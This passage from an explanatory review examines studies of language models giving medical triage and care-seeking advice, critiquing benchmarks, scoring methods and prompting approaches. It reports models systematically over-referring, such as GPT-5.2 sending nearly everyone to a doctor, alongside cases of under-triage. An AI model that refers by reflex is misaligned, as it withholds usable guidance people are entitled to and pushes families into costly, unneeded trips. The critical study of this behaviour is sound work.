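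The language models' overall accuracy, however, was higher on the real descriptions (67.6%) than on the traditional vignettes (57.8%). Thirty of the 45 real cases called for non-emergency care, so a model that always answered "see a doctor, but not urgently" would have scored 66.7%. The higher score therefore does not mean that the models interpreted real patients' descriptions better.

### The same posts with newer models

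In a later study, *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on the same 45 posts, running each case ten times. The newest was GPT-5.2, which they tested in January 2026. The table shows some of the results for the decision between staying at home and seeing a professional. Precision is calculated from the published rates and the share of cases that needed professional care (71%). "Reasoning" means the model worked through the case before answering.

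| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | 100% | 13% | 74% |
| o4-mini-high | 86% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 98% | 26% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 97% | 17% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 100% | 1% | 71% |

Progress on self-care cases did not last. The small reasoning models of spring 2025 advised staying at home in about half of the cases that allowed it, more often than the laypeople in the 2024 study. By GPT-5.2, the rate had fallen back to almost zero. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made 217 errors in 450 answers, and 216 of them were over-referrals. The published figures imply that about 87 of these recommended emergency care for someone who needed only an ordinary appointment. Its precision in deciding whether a patient needed to see anyone at all was the same as if it had referred everybody.

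o4-mini-high had higher specificity, but it gave stay-at-home advice to about 14% of the people who needed a professional, and on this case mix roughly 40% of its stay-at-home advice was wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning referred more people but seems to have better separated those who needed a professional from those who didn't, with a $d'$ of about 1.4 compared with 1.1 for o4-mini-high. So the newer model's lower specificity reflects a lower threshold for referral more than a poorer ability to separate the two groups. These estimates come from 13 self-care cases, three of which no model ever got right.

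o4-mini-high answered each of the 45 posts ten times, and for 20 of them it was right in some runs and wrong in others, even though the wording was identical. A user who rephrases a question and gets different advice may therefore be seeing chance variation rather than an effect of the wording. Choosing the least urgent of the ten answers raised the model's accuracy on self-care cases from 48% to 77%. Kopka and colleagues warn users not to try this, because it could hide a correct emergency recommendation. Their test set contains only two emergencies, too few to show that the method is safe.

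### What people can learn from advice that nearly everyone gets

The more often a model recommends a doctor, the less the recommendation says about a particular person. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{needs care}\mid\text{advice})}{P(\text{does not}\mid\text{advice})}=\frac{P(\text{needs care})}{P(\text{does not})}\times\frac{P(\text{advice}\mid\text{needs care})}{P(\text{advice}\mid\text{does not})}$$

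The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is 1 if people receive the advice equally often whether or not they need care, in which case the advice doesn't change the odds. In the test above, a referral from GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a ratio of about 1.01. A referral from o4-mini-high had a ratio of about 1.7, which is still weak evidence that the person needs care.

Ordinary chatbot answers, however, contain more than a choice between two options, and some of that extra content varies with the patient. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues put 227 real questions from online consultation platforms to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025, with no special instructions. A doctor and a psychologist had rated 77 of the questions as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. Of the 908 answers,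 97% advised consulting a professional in some form, although a third of the questions were low urgency.

That figure overstates over-referral because it includes answers that recommended a doctor only if symptoms lasted or got worse, which is usually good advice for a mild complaint. Without those conditional answers, the share recommending a professional was 88% or 89% for three of the models and 74% for DeepSeek V3. The published counts imply that at least 57% of answers to low-urgency questions contained an unconditional referral. This may still be somewhat high, because GPT-4o sorted the answers and recognized conditional referrals less often than the human raters did.

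The models used their most urgent language mainly for people who needed it. Of 213 answers that told the user to get care urgently, only 15 concerned low-urgency questions. Questions of intermediate or high urgency were about seven times as likely as low-urgency ones to get such an answer. Of the 135 answers without an unconditional referral, only four responded to high-urgency questions. The remaining 560 answers, or 62%, simply told the person to see a doctor.

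"Urgent" meant different things in different models. GPT-4o used urgent language in 23 of its 227 answers, two of them to low-urgency questions, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency questions got weaker language. Claude Sonnet 4 used it in 87 answers, at least 38 of which must have been to questions of intermediate urgency. Someone used to one model's tone could easily misread the other's. Newer models have replaced all four, and the results for GPT-5.2 suggest that a company's next model may have different thresholds.

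### What people leave out when they write to a machine

People may describe their symptoms differently when they expect a machine to read the description. In an experiment published in *Nature Health*, a German-led team asked 500 people to write simulated reports of an unusual headache and of flu-like symptoms, telling them that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), reports meant for a chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency. They averaged 228.7 characters, compared with 255.6 for reports meant for a doctor. The effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

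A difference of 27 characters is only about five words, and whether it matters depends on which words are missing. A patient with an unusual headache could use five words to add "no fever or stiff neck", which would make the headache less worrying, or "started suddenly an hour ago", which would make it more worrying. Shorter reports could therefore lead to unnecessary referrals or missed emergencies. The university's account gives no figures for either, but according to the account, the lower quality can lead even capable models to give wrong advice.

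Wilfried Kunde, who led the study with Moritz Reis, suggests that many people expect an AI to match them to standard patterns and overlook what is particular about their case. Privacy concerns and doubts about the technology may also contribute. The team recommends showing users examples of good descriptions and having the system ask for missing details. Models in CARE-Bench seldom asked for missing details before giving advice.

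Incomplete messages are also a problem in real conversations with chatbots. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, researchers who studied such conversations report that some users left out information, while others did not notice or remember a relevant diagnosis the chatbot had mentioned.

Longer use may partly make up for this. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study in which patients kept diaries of how they used language models, 18 of 25 participants said the models helped them describe their symptoms clearly and accurately. One patient got advice from a model to check the color and texture of secretions every day. But these patients were mostly preparing for doctors' appointments and had days to gather details. Someone deciding whether to go to the emergency department may send one short message and act on the reply.

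Short messages also make it harder to say what counts as an over-referral. The annotators for *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) labeled real patient messages, some of which lacked important details. When the severity was unclear, they assumed the most severe reasonable interpretation, and when two neighboring levels were plausible, they chose the more urgent one. A model that refers the writer of a vague message to a doctor will therefore often match the label. If the annotators had assumed the most likely interpretation, the same advice could count as an over-referral.

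## A Nigerian benchmark where every model scored 100% on safety

A safety score can hide all over-referrals, not just some of them as cautious labeling does. Gabriel, a developer of clinical software, and three co-authors used such a score to test six language models on fever in Nigerian primary care. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six scored 100%.

The intended user is a health worker in a primary health center, so each of the 200 invented cases includes objective data such as temperature, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and, where available, a rapid malaria test. The models chose between three dispositions:

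- treat here, at the health center, with a review after 24 hours
- refer today, without an emergency
- refer now, within an hour

Over-referral here means sending on a patient whom the health center could have treated. By the reference answers, 100 patients needed to leave at once, 60 needed referral the same day and 40 could stay. (The breakdown by disease lists 47 "treat here" cases, all of them uncomplicated malaria, so the status of seven is unclear.)

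One author assigned all the reference answers from international and Nigerian guidelines, and no panel of physicians checked them. That author also developed Iyawo, a product for health centers that runs on Claude Sonnet, the most accurate model in the test. The results don't support the published conclusion that "clinically engineered systems" beat general-purpose models by up to 28.5 percentage points. All six models got the same prompt, and the 28.5-point gap is between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a much smaller Llama model.

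### Full marks for referring everyone

The safety score is the share of the 100 emergencies for which a model did not answer "treat here". The table also includes three imaginary systems that give every patient the same answer.

| System | Accuracy | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.5% | 100% |
| *Always "refer now"* | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0% | 100% |
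| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 100% |
| *Always "refer today"* | 30% | 100% |
| *Always "treat here"* | 20% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 1.0% | 100% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.5% | 100% |

A system that sent every patient to the hospital immediately would match the best model on safety and beat two of the Llama models on accuracy. A system that always answered "refer today" would also score 100% on safety, even though every patient with meningitis or cerebral malaria might leave for the hospital hours too late.

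Qwen 3 and GPT OSS gave almost no answers that the scoring program could read. Missing answers counted as safe because they were not "treat here", so a system could score 100% on this measure without giving any advice. Both models reason before they answer, and the 150-token limit probably cut them off. For each model, the researchers reviewed 20 responses that the program could not read and found sensible clinical reasoning in them.

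Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the models may prefer referral when in doubt, and that their analysis cannot distinguish this from real recognition of serious illness. They also acknowledge that it does not measure over-referral, which they leave to a later version. But the benchmark already contained cases that needed no referral, and a table comparing the models' answers with the reference answers would have shown how many of those patients each model referred. Without that table, the conclusion that modern models "exhibit safe triage behaviour" is much too strong.

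The accuracy figures don't show how often the models over-referred. Claude Sonnet made 65 errors, which could all have been over-referrals among the 100 less urgent patients, or all emergencies that it lowered to "refer today". Its accuracy and safety score would be the same in either case.

### Emergencies lowered by one level

Two of the models must have missed emergencies despite their perfect safety scores. Llama 3.1 8B got 78 cases right in total, so at least 22 of the 100 emergencies did not get "refer now". None got "treat here", so those cases got either "refer today" or an unreadable answer. By the same reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B missed at least 14. The true numbers are probably higher, because these minimums assume that each model got every less urgent case wrong. The delay matters because bacterial meningitis and severe sepsis kill more than a fifth of patients who don't get prompt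 hospital treatment.

Splitting sensitivity in two makes this kind of error visible:

$$\text{strict sensitivity}=\frac{\text{emergencies told to go now}}{\text{all emergencies}}$$

$$\text{lenient sensitivity}=\frac{\text{emergencies told to go now or today}}{\text{all emergencies}}$$

The safety score is lenient sensitivity plus credit for unreadable answers. If a model always gives a readable answer, the difference between its lenient and strict sensitivity is the share of emergencies it rated one level too low. A system that always answers "refer today" scores 100% on the lenient measure and 0% on the strict one. Always answering "refer now" scores 100% on both, so even strict sensitivity doesn't detect over-referral.

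The middle category helps with that because it is the only one of the three in which a model can err in both directions. For patients who should go today, evaluators can measure how often the model sends them at once and how often it keeps them at the health center. Both rates are needed because a small difference between them could mean few errors or many that cancel out. A model that errs because the cases are hard should make some of each error, while one with a low referral threshold will mostly err upward. In the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, every error at the two middle levels was upward.

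### Referral where the hospital is far away

A person sent unnecessarily to a nearby emergency department in a city will usually at least see a doctor, but a person referred to a hospital in rural Nigeria may never get there. *Community access to rectal artesunate for malaria (CARAMAL)* (Lengeler, Burri and colleagues, 2022) describes a study area in Adamawa State with three small hospitals for about 130,000 children under five. Most care came from 77 primary health facilities and 500 community health workers, who received little or no pay.

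In the same project, Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues (*Effectiveness of rectal artesunate as pre-referral treatment for severe malaria in children*, 2022) followed 589 children in that area who had a positive malaria test and a danger sign such as convulsions. Only 41.3% are known to have reached a referral facility, 45.8% did not go, and the researchers could not confirm what happened to the rest. About a third of the children arrived by the day after referral.

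Money is a large part of the explanation. Parents interviewed for *Compliance With Referral Advice After Treatment With Prereferral Rectal Artesunate* agreed that the main obstacle was the actual or expected cost of hospital care. Most families in that study still followed the advice, which the researchers credit to the community health workers' training. In an earlier trial described by Lengeler and colleagues, 87% of African patients reached a referral facility, helped in some cases by transport that the trial provided. Poor completion is therefore not inevitable, but a model's advice doesn't provide transport or cover hospital costs.

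Arriving doesn't guarantee full treatment either. According to *Health worker compliance with severe malaria treatment guidelines*, only 2.7% of 1,051 children admitted with severe malaria in the Nigerian area got both the injection and the course of tablets that guidelines require. Nearly all the referred children whom Hetzel and colleagues could monitor there got an injection, so the missing treatment was the tablets.

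Referrals that patients don't complete may even do harm. Langet, Faye and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, studied oximeters and software meant to help primary care staff in Kenya and Senegal recognize severely ill children. Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues (2025) ran the companion trial, published under the same main title, with 157,677 children in India and Tanzania. Staff who had the tools made two to four times as many urgent referrals, but few of the referred children reached a hospital. Among children aged two months to five years, severe complications were slightly more common with the oximeters (0.3%) than without them (0.1%).

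Beynon and colleagues suggest one possible reason. Health workers give a referred child a single dose of medicine for the journey, but give a child diagnosed with a milder illness a full course of tablets. A referred child whose family stays at home therefore gets less treatment. The evidence is weak because complications were rare, most of the excess came from hospital admissions without a recorded referral, and staff may have failed to record referrals that parents declined.

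The mechanism would nevertheless apply to the "treat here" cases in the Nigerian benchmark. A full course of tablets from the health center cures uncomplicated malaria. If a model advises referral and the health worker leaves treatment to the hospital, a child whose family can't afford the trip goes without that cure. Families may also be less likely to make the trip for a mild illness. Langet and colleagues cite findings from Uganda that caregivers completed referrals more often when a child had danger signs.

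Health workers' time is scarce too. Community health extension workers are the main staff of these centers, and Nigeria has fewer than one for every 5,000 patients.

### Scoring the unnecessary referrals

A test can detect over-referral only if it includes patients who need no referral and reports their results separately from those for emergencies. Hua and colleagues did both in CARE-Bench. The patients who need no referral should also have varied complaints. In the Nigerian benchmark they all have malaria, so even a published specificity would mostly show whether a model recognizes uncomplicated malaria.

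Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from a clinical software company, uses blanket referral as the zero point of its scale. Twenty models read 900 invented summaries of symptoms and history, of the kind a family doctor might see before an appointment. Of these patients, 640 needed escalation, meaning urgent referral or a test the practice could not do, and 260 needed only routine care. A missed serious case costs seven points, an unnecessary escalation costs one, and so does escalating a serious case while naming the wrong danger. The two groups of patients have equal weight. The score is then

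$$100\times\frac{\text{cost of flagging everyone}-\text{cost of the model}}{\text{cost of flagging everyone}}$$

where "flagging everyone" means naming a possible heart attack in every patient. The table shows five of the models.

| System | Score | Serious cases missed | Routine cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.8 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.9 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
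| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.9 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| *Flagging everyone* | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −116.6 | 49.4% | 6.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 missed nearly the same share of serious cases, but GPT-5.2 escalated many more people who needed only routine care. A safety score like the Nigerian benchmark's would have shown no difference between them. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate of unnecessary escalation but missed about half of the serious cases.

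The overall score is less convincing than the two error rates. A system that flagged everyone and named the right danger each time would score 42.7, higher than five of the 20 models, without distinguishing the cases that needed escalation. Combining the errors into one number also hides a judgment about how bad each error is, and Cortico Health Technologies calls its seven-to-one ratio provisional.

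Another weakness is that three of the ranked models helped produce or validate the labels. Claude Fable 5.1 (ranked second) and GPT-6 Astra (fourth) wrote the reference judgments used to validate them, and Claude Opus 5.5 (first) helped draft the rules that produce them. Clinicians have not finished their own check. The company also set aside cases whose right answer could not be known from the summary, so the error rates describe fairly clear-cut patients. In an audit, its AI reviewers judged 27.0% of answers on such cases unsafe, compared with 14.8% on the cases it kept.

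Unnecessary escalations were also concentrated in a few complaints. Eighteen models escalated at least 15 of the 18 cases of localized swelling, and 12 escalated at least 17 of the 18 cases of bronchitis. These two conditions could account for up to half of Claude Opus 5.5's unnecessary escalations. The benchmark is a good example of how to report over-referral, but clinicians need to confirm its exact rates and rankings.

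Even when a study reports separate error rates, readers need a realistic base rate to estimate what share of alarms would be correct in practice. *MATRI* (2026), which describes a maternal health assistant, reports that the system detected 86.7% of emergencies and that 89.7% of the cases it flagged were emergencies (its precision). The published rates imply that 90 of the 150 test profiles were emergencies and that the system raised nine false alarms among the other 60, a specificity of 85%. If only 2% of real users had an emergency, its precision would be about 11%.

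Half of the patients in the Nigerian benchmark needed emergency referral. Gabriel and colleagues write that this reflects the patients seen at 19 health centers over two weeks in April 2026. Studies of ordinary primary care find far fewer emergencies, so staff may have used the new software mostly for patients who worried them. Before new tools arrived in Kenya and Senegal, Langet and colleagues found severe illness recorded in 1.5% of sick children aged two months to five years, and staff urgently referred 0.4%. Those figures may be too low for feverish patients in Nigeria, and staff surely overlooked some severe illness. Langet and colleagues cite an earlier Nigerian study that found referral rates of 3.0% with paper guidelines and 9.5% with decision-support software.

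At the 1.5% rate, 15 of every 1,000 sick children would be severely ill. A model that caught all 15 and had a specificity of 90%, higher than that of most systems discussed so far, would also refer about 99 of the other 985. It would refer about 114 children in total, compared with the roughly four per 1,000 that staff in Kenya and Senegal had been urgently referring. Nearly seven in eight of the 114 families would have to pay for a trip their child did not need.

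## Replacing the model's judgement with written triage rules

Many nurses on telephone advice lines, who also cannot examine the patient, work from written protocols. For each common complaint, a protocol lists questions and ties each one to a disposition. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) had a language model follow such protocols instead of judging urgency itself. Their system made no over-referrals on 50 test scenarios, but the owner of the protocols also wrote those scenarios, and the system did much worse on vignettes from elsewhere.

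### From a nurse's note to a disposition

ALLMTS starts from the note that a triage nurse writes during a call, not from the patient's own message. The test notes have a median length of 81 words and cover the main complaint, its history, other symptoms and past illnesses. One describes a 59-year-old woman whose left arm suddenly went weak and recovered within five minutes, and who has no headache or trouble with speech or vision.

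The system runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and handles each note in four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 extracts the patient's age and sex, if the note gives them, and the main reason for the call.
2. A search program compares the note with the titles of 314 adult protocols. GPT-5.2 then chooses one protocol from the 50 closest matches.
3. GPT-5.2 answers every question in that protocol with yes or no. Some questions have several parts or an exception. One asks about vomit containing blood or black material, but excludes a few red streaks that appeared only once.
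4. A fixed rule goes through the answers from the most urgent level down, and the first "yes" sets the disposition. Some questions lead to a different protocol instead, and GPT-5.2 then answers the questions in that one.

The reference answer for the woman with the weak arm is to go to the emergency department now, even though she has recovered, because such brief weakness can be a warning sign of a stroke.

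GPT-5.2 never chooses a level of care in this system. Home care has its own questions, so it is not the default. If every answer is no, the system makes no recommendation, which happened in 9 of 566 scenarios. The system treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent.

### Results on the protocols' own scenarios

Janiszewski and colleagues reran two earlier prompting methods on GPT-5.2, one from a 2023 study of GPT-3 by Levine and colleagues and the other from a 2025 study by Gaber and colleagues. Both methods rely on the model's own knowledge to judge urgency.

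| Method, 50 scenarios | Correct | Over-referral | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Levine and colleagues' prompts | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Gaber and colleagues' prompts | 58% | 24% | 18% |

Some of the 20% may come from how the researchers matched different triage scales. One protocol disposition, with a time limit of one hour, is to go to an emergency department or urgent care center now unless the patient's doctor reviews the case first. The researchers counted this as "1 day" on Levine and colleagues' four-level scale, so they scored GPT-5.2 as over-referring if it called such a case an emergency.

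They also compared ALLMTS with simpler uses of GPT-5.2 on all 566 scenarios, which include the 50 above.

| Method, 566 scenarios | Correct | Over-referral | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 with the protocol's text in the prompt | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 2% | 4% |

The 44% over-referral rate is high partly because the protocols distinguish so many dispositions. When GPT-5.2 had to choose among only five broad levels, its rate was 25%.

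Over-referral fell by 42 percentage points, 40 of which came from putting the protocol's text in the prompt. Having GPT-5.2 answer each question separately added little accuracy, but it made every recommendation traceable to a specific question. Searching the web for triage guidelines helped only slightly, so the improvement apparently depended on these particular rules.

GPT-5.2 also got the same 12 of the 50 scenarios wrong in all ten runs with the five broad levels. This could be because its threshold for referral was lower than the protocols', like the shifted cut-offs that relabeling partly corrected in psychiatric triage. But the protocols may also have supplied clinical distinctions that GPT-5.2 did not make without them.

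### A test written by the owner of the rules

LaGrange Medical Software owns the protocols, and its clinical staff produced the scenarios. A language model wrote first drafts, nurse editors revised them, and five triage nurses checked the results. Each scenario tests one question in one protocol. All five ALLMTS researchers are affiliated with Vstorm, LaGrange's software development partner on the system. LaGrange also has a commercial interest in AI triage. In July 2026, Lumeris (2026) announced a partnership to build the protocols' content into its AI symptom checker.

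The small sample is a fairly minor problem. With no over-referrals in 50 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, but the full set gives 2%.

A more serious problem is that the reference answers come from the same protocols that the system follows. The 98% shows that GPT-5.2 can find and apply the right rule. If the protocols sent every patient with a cough to the emergency department, a system that followed them would score just as well. Likewise, the 44% measures how often GPT-5.2 was more cautious than the protocols, not how many patients it would refer unnecessarily.

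Janiszewski and colleagues also tested ALLMTS on two sets of adult vignettes that other researchers had written.

| Vignettes | Correct | Over-referral | Under-triage or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 from the 2015 symptom checker audit | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| 43 from Levine and colleagues | 41% | 25% | 34% |

The first result is about the same as the 57% that the symptom checkers scored in 2015 on all 45 cases. On the second set, more than half of the errors were failures to recommend anything, which count as under-triage. The published rates therefore imply that when ALLMTS did make a recommendation, it was right in about 60% of cases and too urgent in more than a third.

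Models using their own judgment have done much better on Levine and colleagues' vignettes. In *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro listed likely diagnoses, then reasoned step by step about urgency. They got 92% of the 48 cases right, and most errors were over-referrals. The vignettes may have been in the models' training data, and Janiszewski and colleagues did not report results for GPT-5.2 alone on them. Still, the gap is too large to assume that written rules improve triage in general.

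Clinical experts told the ALLMTS team that the outside vignettes gave too little information to triage under the protocols without a clarifying question. Many messages from people at home give just as little. If someone writes only that they feel dizzy, ALLMTS has to answer "no" to any question about weakness on one side of the body. Assuming that anything unmentioned is absent reduces over-referral, but it also means missing more emergencies. GPT-5.2 on its own had the same instruction, so the instruction does not explain its higher over-referral rate. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can mark a fact as unknown and then ask about it, as models are expected to do in CARE-Bench.

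### How cautious the protocols are

The protocols' structure favors caution, because a single "yes" at a high level overrides everything below it. Suppose a harmless case has a probability $f$ of triggering each of the $n$ questions above its proper level, and that these events are independent. Then

$$P(\text{over-referral})=1-(1-f)^n$$

If a harmless case has an independent 1% chance of triggering each of 20 referral questions, 18% of harmless cases would be over-referred. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how individually reasonable questions can together produce many unnecessary referrals. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User’s Guide* (2026) has a section on "Risk Management Strategies to Prevent Adverse Outcomes", which also suggests some caution on the publisher's part.

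Even so, language models often recommend more urgent care than protocols do, as GPT-5.2 did in the ALLMTS test. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, a small feasibility study, tested three public models on whether patients having cancer treatment could safely stay at home. The researchers did not tell the models to use UKONS, the telephone protocol that supplied the reference answers. The models recognized every urgent case. But for patients on combined therapy, they tended to recommend immediate or same-day assessment for complaints such as a persistent cough or a single episode of vomiting, for which the protocol calls for a review within 24 hours.

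Neither comparison shows whether the protocols themselves refer too many people. To find out, researchers would need to follow callers and see who had needed care. The closest evidence is the 13% and 25% over-referral on the outside vignettes, where the reference answers did not come from the protocols. But GPT-5.2 may have misapplied some rules to such short descriptions, and the researchers again had to match different scales.

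An advantage of written protocols is that people can dispute and change their thresholds. Book, Feirer and Maynard (2026) explain in *Tips for Reviewing and Implementing STCC Annual Telehealth Updates* that the publisher revises its protocols every year to reflect new research and national guidelines. If one question sends too many people to the emergency department, an editor can rewrite it. With a chatbot, a new model version can shift the threshold without anyone deciding to change it.

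### Showing the model solved cases

Another way to teach a model where the boundaries lie is to put solved cases in the prompt. Xu, Zhao and Huang tried this in 2025 with eight models and 48 short vignettes, 12 at each of four levels of urgency. For each vignette, the prompt contained the other 47 with their correct answers. According to a software vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, average triage accuracy rose from 76.8% to 86.2%, and the share of answers at least as urgent as the reference answer from 89.1% to 94.5%.

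The summary also describes a rise in "over-triage" from 53% to 66%, which makes the solved cases look like a trade of unnecessary referrals for safety. But these percentages are shares of the errors. The accuracy and safety figures imply the following counts, out of 384 answers:

| | Without solved cases | With solved cases |
|---|---|---|
| Over-referrals | 47 | 32 |
| Under-triage errors | 42 | 21 |

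Over-referrals fell by about a third and under-triage errors by half, so over-referrals made up a larger share of the remaining errors. Moving the referral threshold alone could not have reduced both kinds of error. The solved cases therefore helped the models tell the triage levels apart, at least as the vignettes define them.

The improvement would probably be smaller on new cases. All 47 examples came from the same set as the test case, so they showed the models how the set's creators assign urgency. The full set also had 12 cases at each urgency level, so a model could have found the answer by checking which level had only 11 examples. There is no evidence that the models did this, but a test should rule it out.

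Real patient messages are harder to triage. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* tested six models on sorting 300 messages into four levels, with zero, four or 12 solved examples in the prompt. The models' average macro F1 was 0.351 with no examples, 0.356 with four and 0.406 with 12, though some models did worse with four than with none.

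GPT-4o-mini with 12 examples had the lowest under-triage rate, 5.3%. However, the published comparisons between models imply that it got only 122 of the 300 messages right, so it must have over-referred 162 (54%). It still rated 10 of the 26 emergencies one level too low. The prompt told models to choose the higher-risk level when unsure, but the annotators had done the same, so GPT-4o-mini was far more cautious than labels that already leaned towards caution. Neither of the two annotators was acting as a clinician, so the exact error rates are uncertain.

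The study does not report over-referral for each number of examples, and it gives under-triage rates only for each leading model's best setting. The rise in macro F1 could therefore reflect fewer unnecessary referrals, fewer missed cases or both.

The researchers also simulated accepting an answer only when two models agreed and sending the other messages to a human reviewer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B agreed on self-care for 72 messages and were correct for 66 of them. That would spare 66 of the 144 self-care patients a referral, but six people would be wrongly told to stay at home. When the two models agreed that a clinician should review a message within 24 to 48 hours, they were right only 24% of the time, so agreement offers little protection when both models are too cautious.

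### Prompts based on how experts decide

A prompt can also describe a way of reasoning without giving rules or examples. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (April 2026), Kopka and Feufel took two such prompts from research on how people decide under uncertainty. The "recognition-primed" prompt asks the model whether the case resembles a familiar one, what people usually do in such cases, and whether that would work here. The "data-frame" prompt asks the model to form an interpretation, look for facts that do not fit, and revise it if necessary.

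Ten OpenAI models were tested on the 45 forum posts that Kopka and colleagues had collected, with ten runs per post. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Reference answer | Standard prompt | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| Non-emergency care | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |

Both prompts reduced over-referral of self-care cases without lowering average accuracy on non-emergency cases. But that accuracy combines errors in both directions, so it could stay the same if the model sent fewer people to the emergency department and wrongly told more to stay at home. Across all three prompts, about 6% of the answers for people who needed an ordinary appointment told them to stay at home. The study does not give this rate for each prompt, so some of the improvement may come from a higher threshold for referring anyone.

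GPT-4.1 shows signs of such a shift. With the recognition-primed prompt, its accuracy rose from 0% to 44% on self-care cases but fell from 90% to 83% on non-emergency cases. With the data-frame prompt, it missed an emergency in 4 of 20 answers. Together, the ten models missed an emergency in 6 of 400 answers with the new prompts and in none of 200 with the standard prompt, though all 600 answers concern the same two patients.

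Part of the benefit may come from writing out an analysis, which the standard prompt did not request. Kopka and Feufel did not test a plain instruction to think first, but they point out that models with built-in reasoning also improved. For example, o3 went from 13% to 35% on self-care cases.

Neither prompt made much difference to GPT-5.2, the newest model they tested, which got at most 3% of self-care cases right with or without its reasoning mode. In the ALLMTS test, the same model's over-referral rate fell from 44% to 4% when the prompt included the relevant protocol. The two tests used very different cases, but the contrast suggests that telling GPT-5.2 which complaints can be managed at home helps more than advising it on how to think about them.

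## Why models lean towards referral, and where they do not

In most tests so far, language models sent too many people to a doctor. They might be responding sensibly to missing information, or their referral threshold might be too low. They might tend to choose answers near the middle of any scale, or have learned caution from safety training or from the rubrics used to score their answers. The test format might also produce the pattern. Tests in which models recommended too little care are especially useful for judging these explanations.

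### Tests where models recommended too little

In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) simulated interviews between doctors and patients with headache or facial pain. The doctor covered all 40 listed clinical features in some transcripts and only eight in others. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini then chose between the emergency department, a review within 48 hours, routine follow-up in one to six months, and self-management.

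With a full history, GPT-5.2 gave one of the two least urgent answers to 7.0% of patients with a life- or sight-threatening condition, and GPT-5-mini to 9.3%. With only eight features, the rates were 42.9% and 54.8% (18 and 23 of 42 patients). The scale had no option between 48 hours and a month, so a model could not recommend a visit the following week. Even so, a clinician who knew this little would normally ask more questions or arrange a prompt review.

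In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five models records from a Boston emergency department, including vital signs. The models rated each case on the Emergency Severity Index, the five-level scale that most American triage nurses use. Gemini 3 Flash assigned the top level, for patients who need resuscitation, in 1.6% of cases, while the nurses assigned it in 16.8%. The model rated 78% of the nurses' top-level patients one level lower. The other four models also underused the top level.

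Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, gave GPT-4o-mini Japanese vignettes and ten possible actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. In cases with warning signs, 99.7% to 100% of its main recommendations were not urgent enough. It usually chose self-care for a sudden severe headache, a swollen face with throat discomfort, and bleeding that would not stop. It also rarely over-referred mild cases. Harada's main measure accepted a clinic visit for these, but at most 5.0% of recommendations were too urgent even under a stricter measure that accepted nothing beyond a pharmacist.

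Models can refer dental patients to too few types of care, which is a different error from underestimating how urgent their cases are. In *Dental-TriageBench*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the complaints and X-rays of 246 real patients and asked which of eight types of dental care each patient should be referred to. Almost four in five patients needed more than one type. Averaged across the eight types, the best model identified 49% of the necessary referrals, GPT-5.2 identified 32%, and junior dentists identified 61%.

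The same model can err in both directions. GPT-5.2 referred nearly everyone in the forum posts that Kopka and colleagues collected, including 99% of the people who could have stayed at home. Yet it underestimated the urgency of many dangerous headaches. GPT-4o-mini over-referred 54% of real patient messages in one test and recommended self-care for severe bleeding in another. A fixed level of caution in each model cannot explain these results.

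### Missing information

If models refer people for lack of reassuring facts, removing facts should increase referrals. ChatGPT Health fits this prediction on home-care cases, which it referred far more often when examination findings were left out. The results from rerunning the same vignettes on six other models fit it poorly. The table pools the verdicts of the two language models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used to grade free-text answers.

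| Version of the case | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| With objective data | 76 of 720 (11%) | 34 of 720 (5%) |
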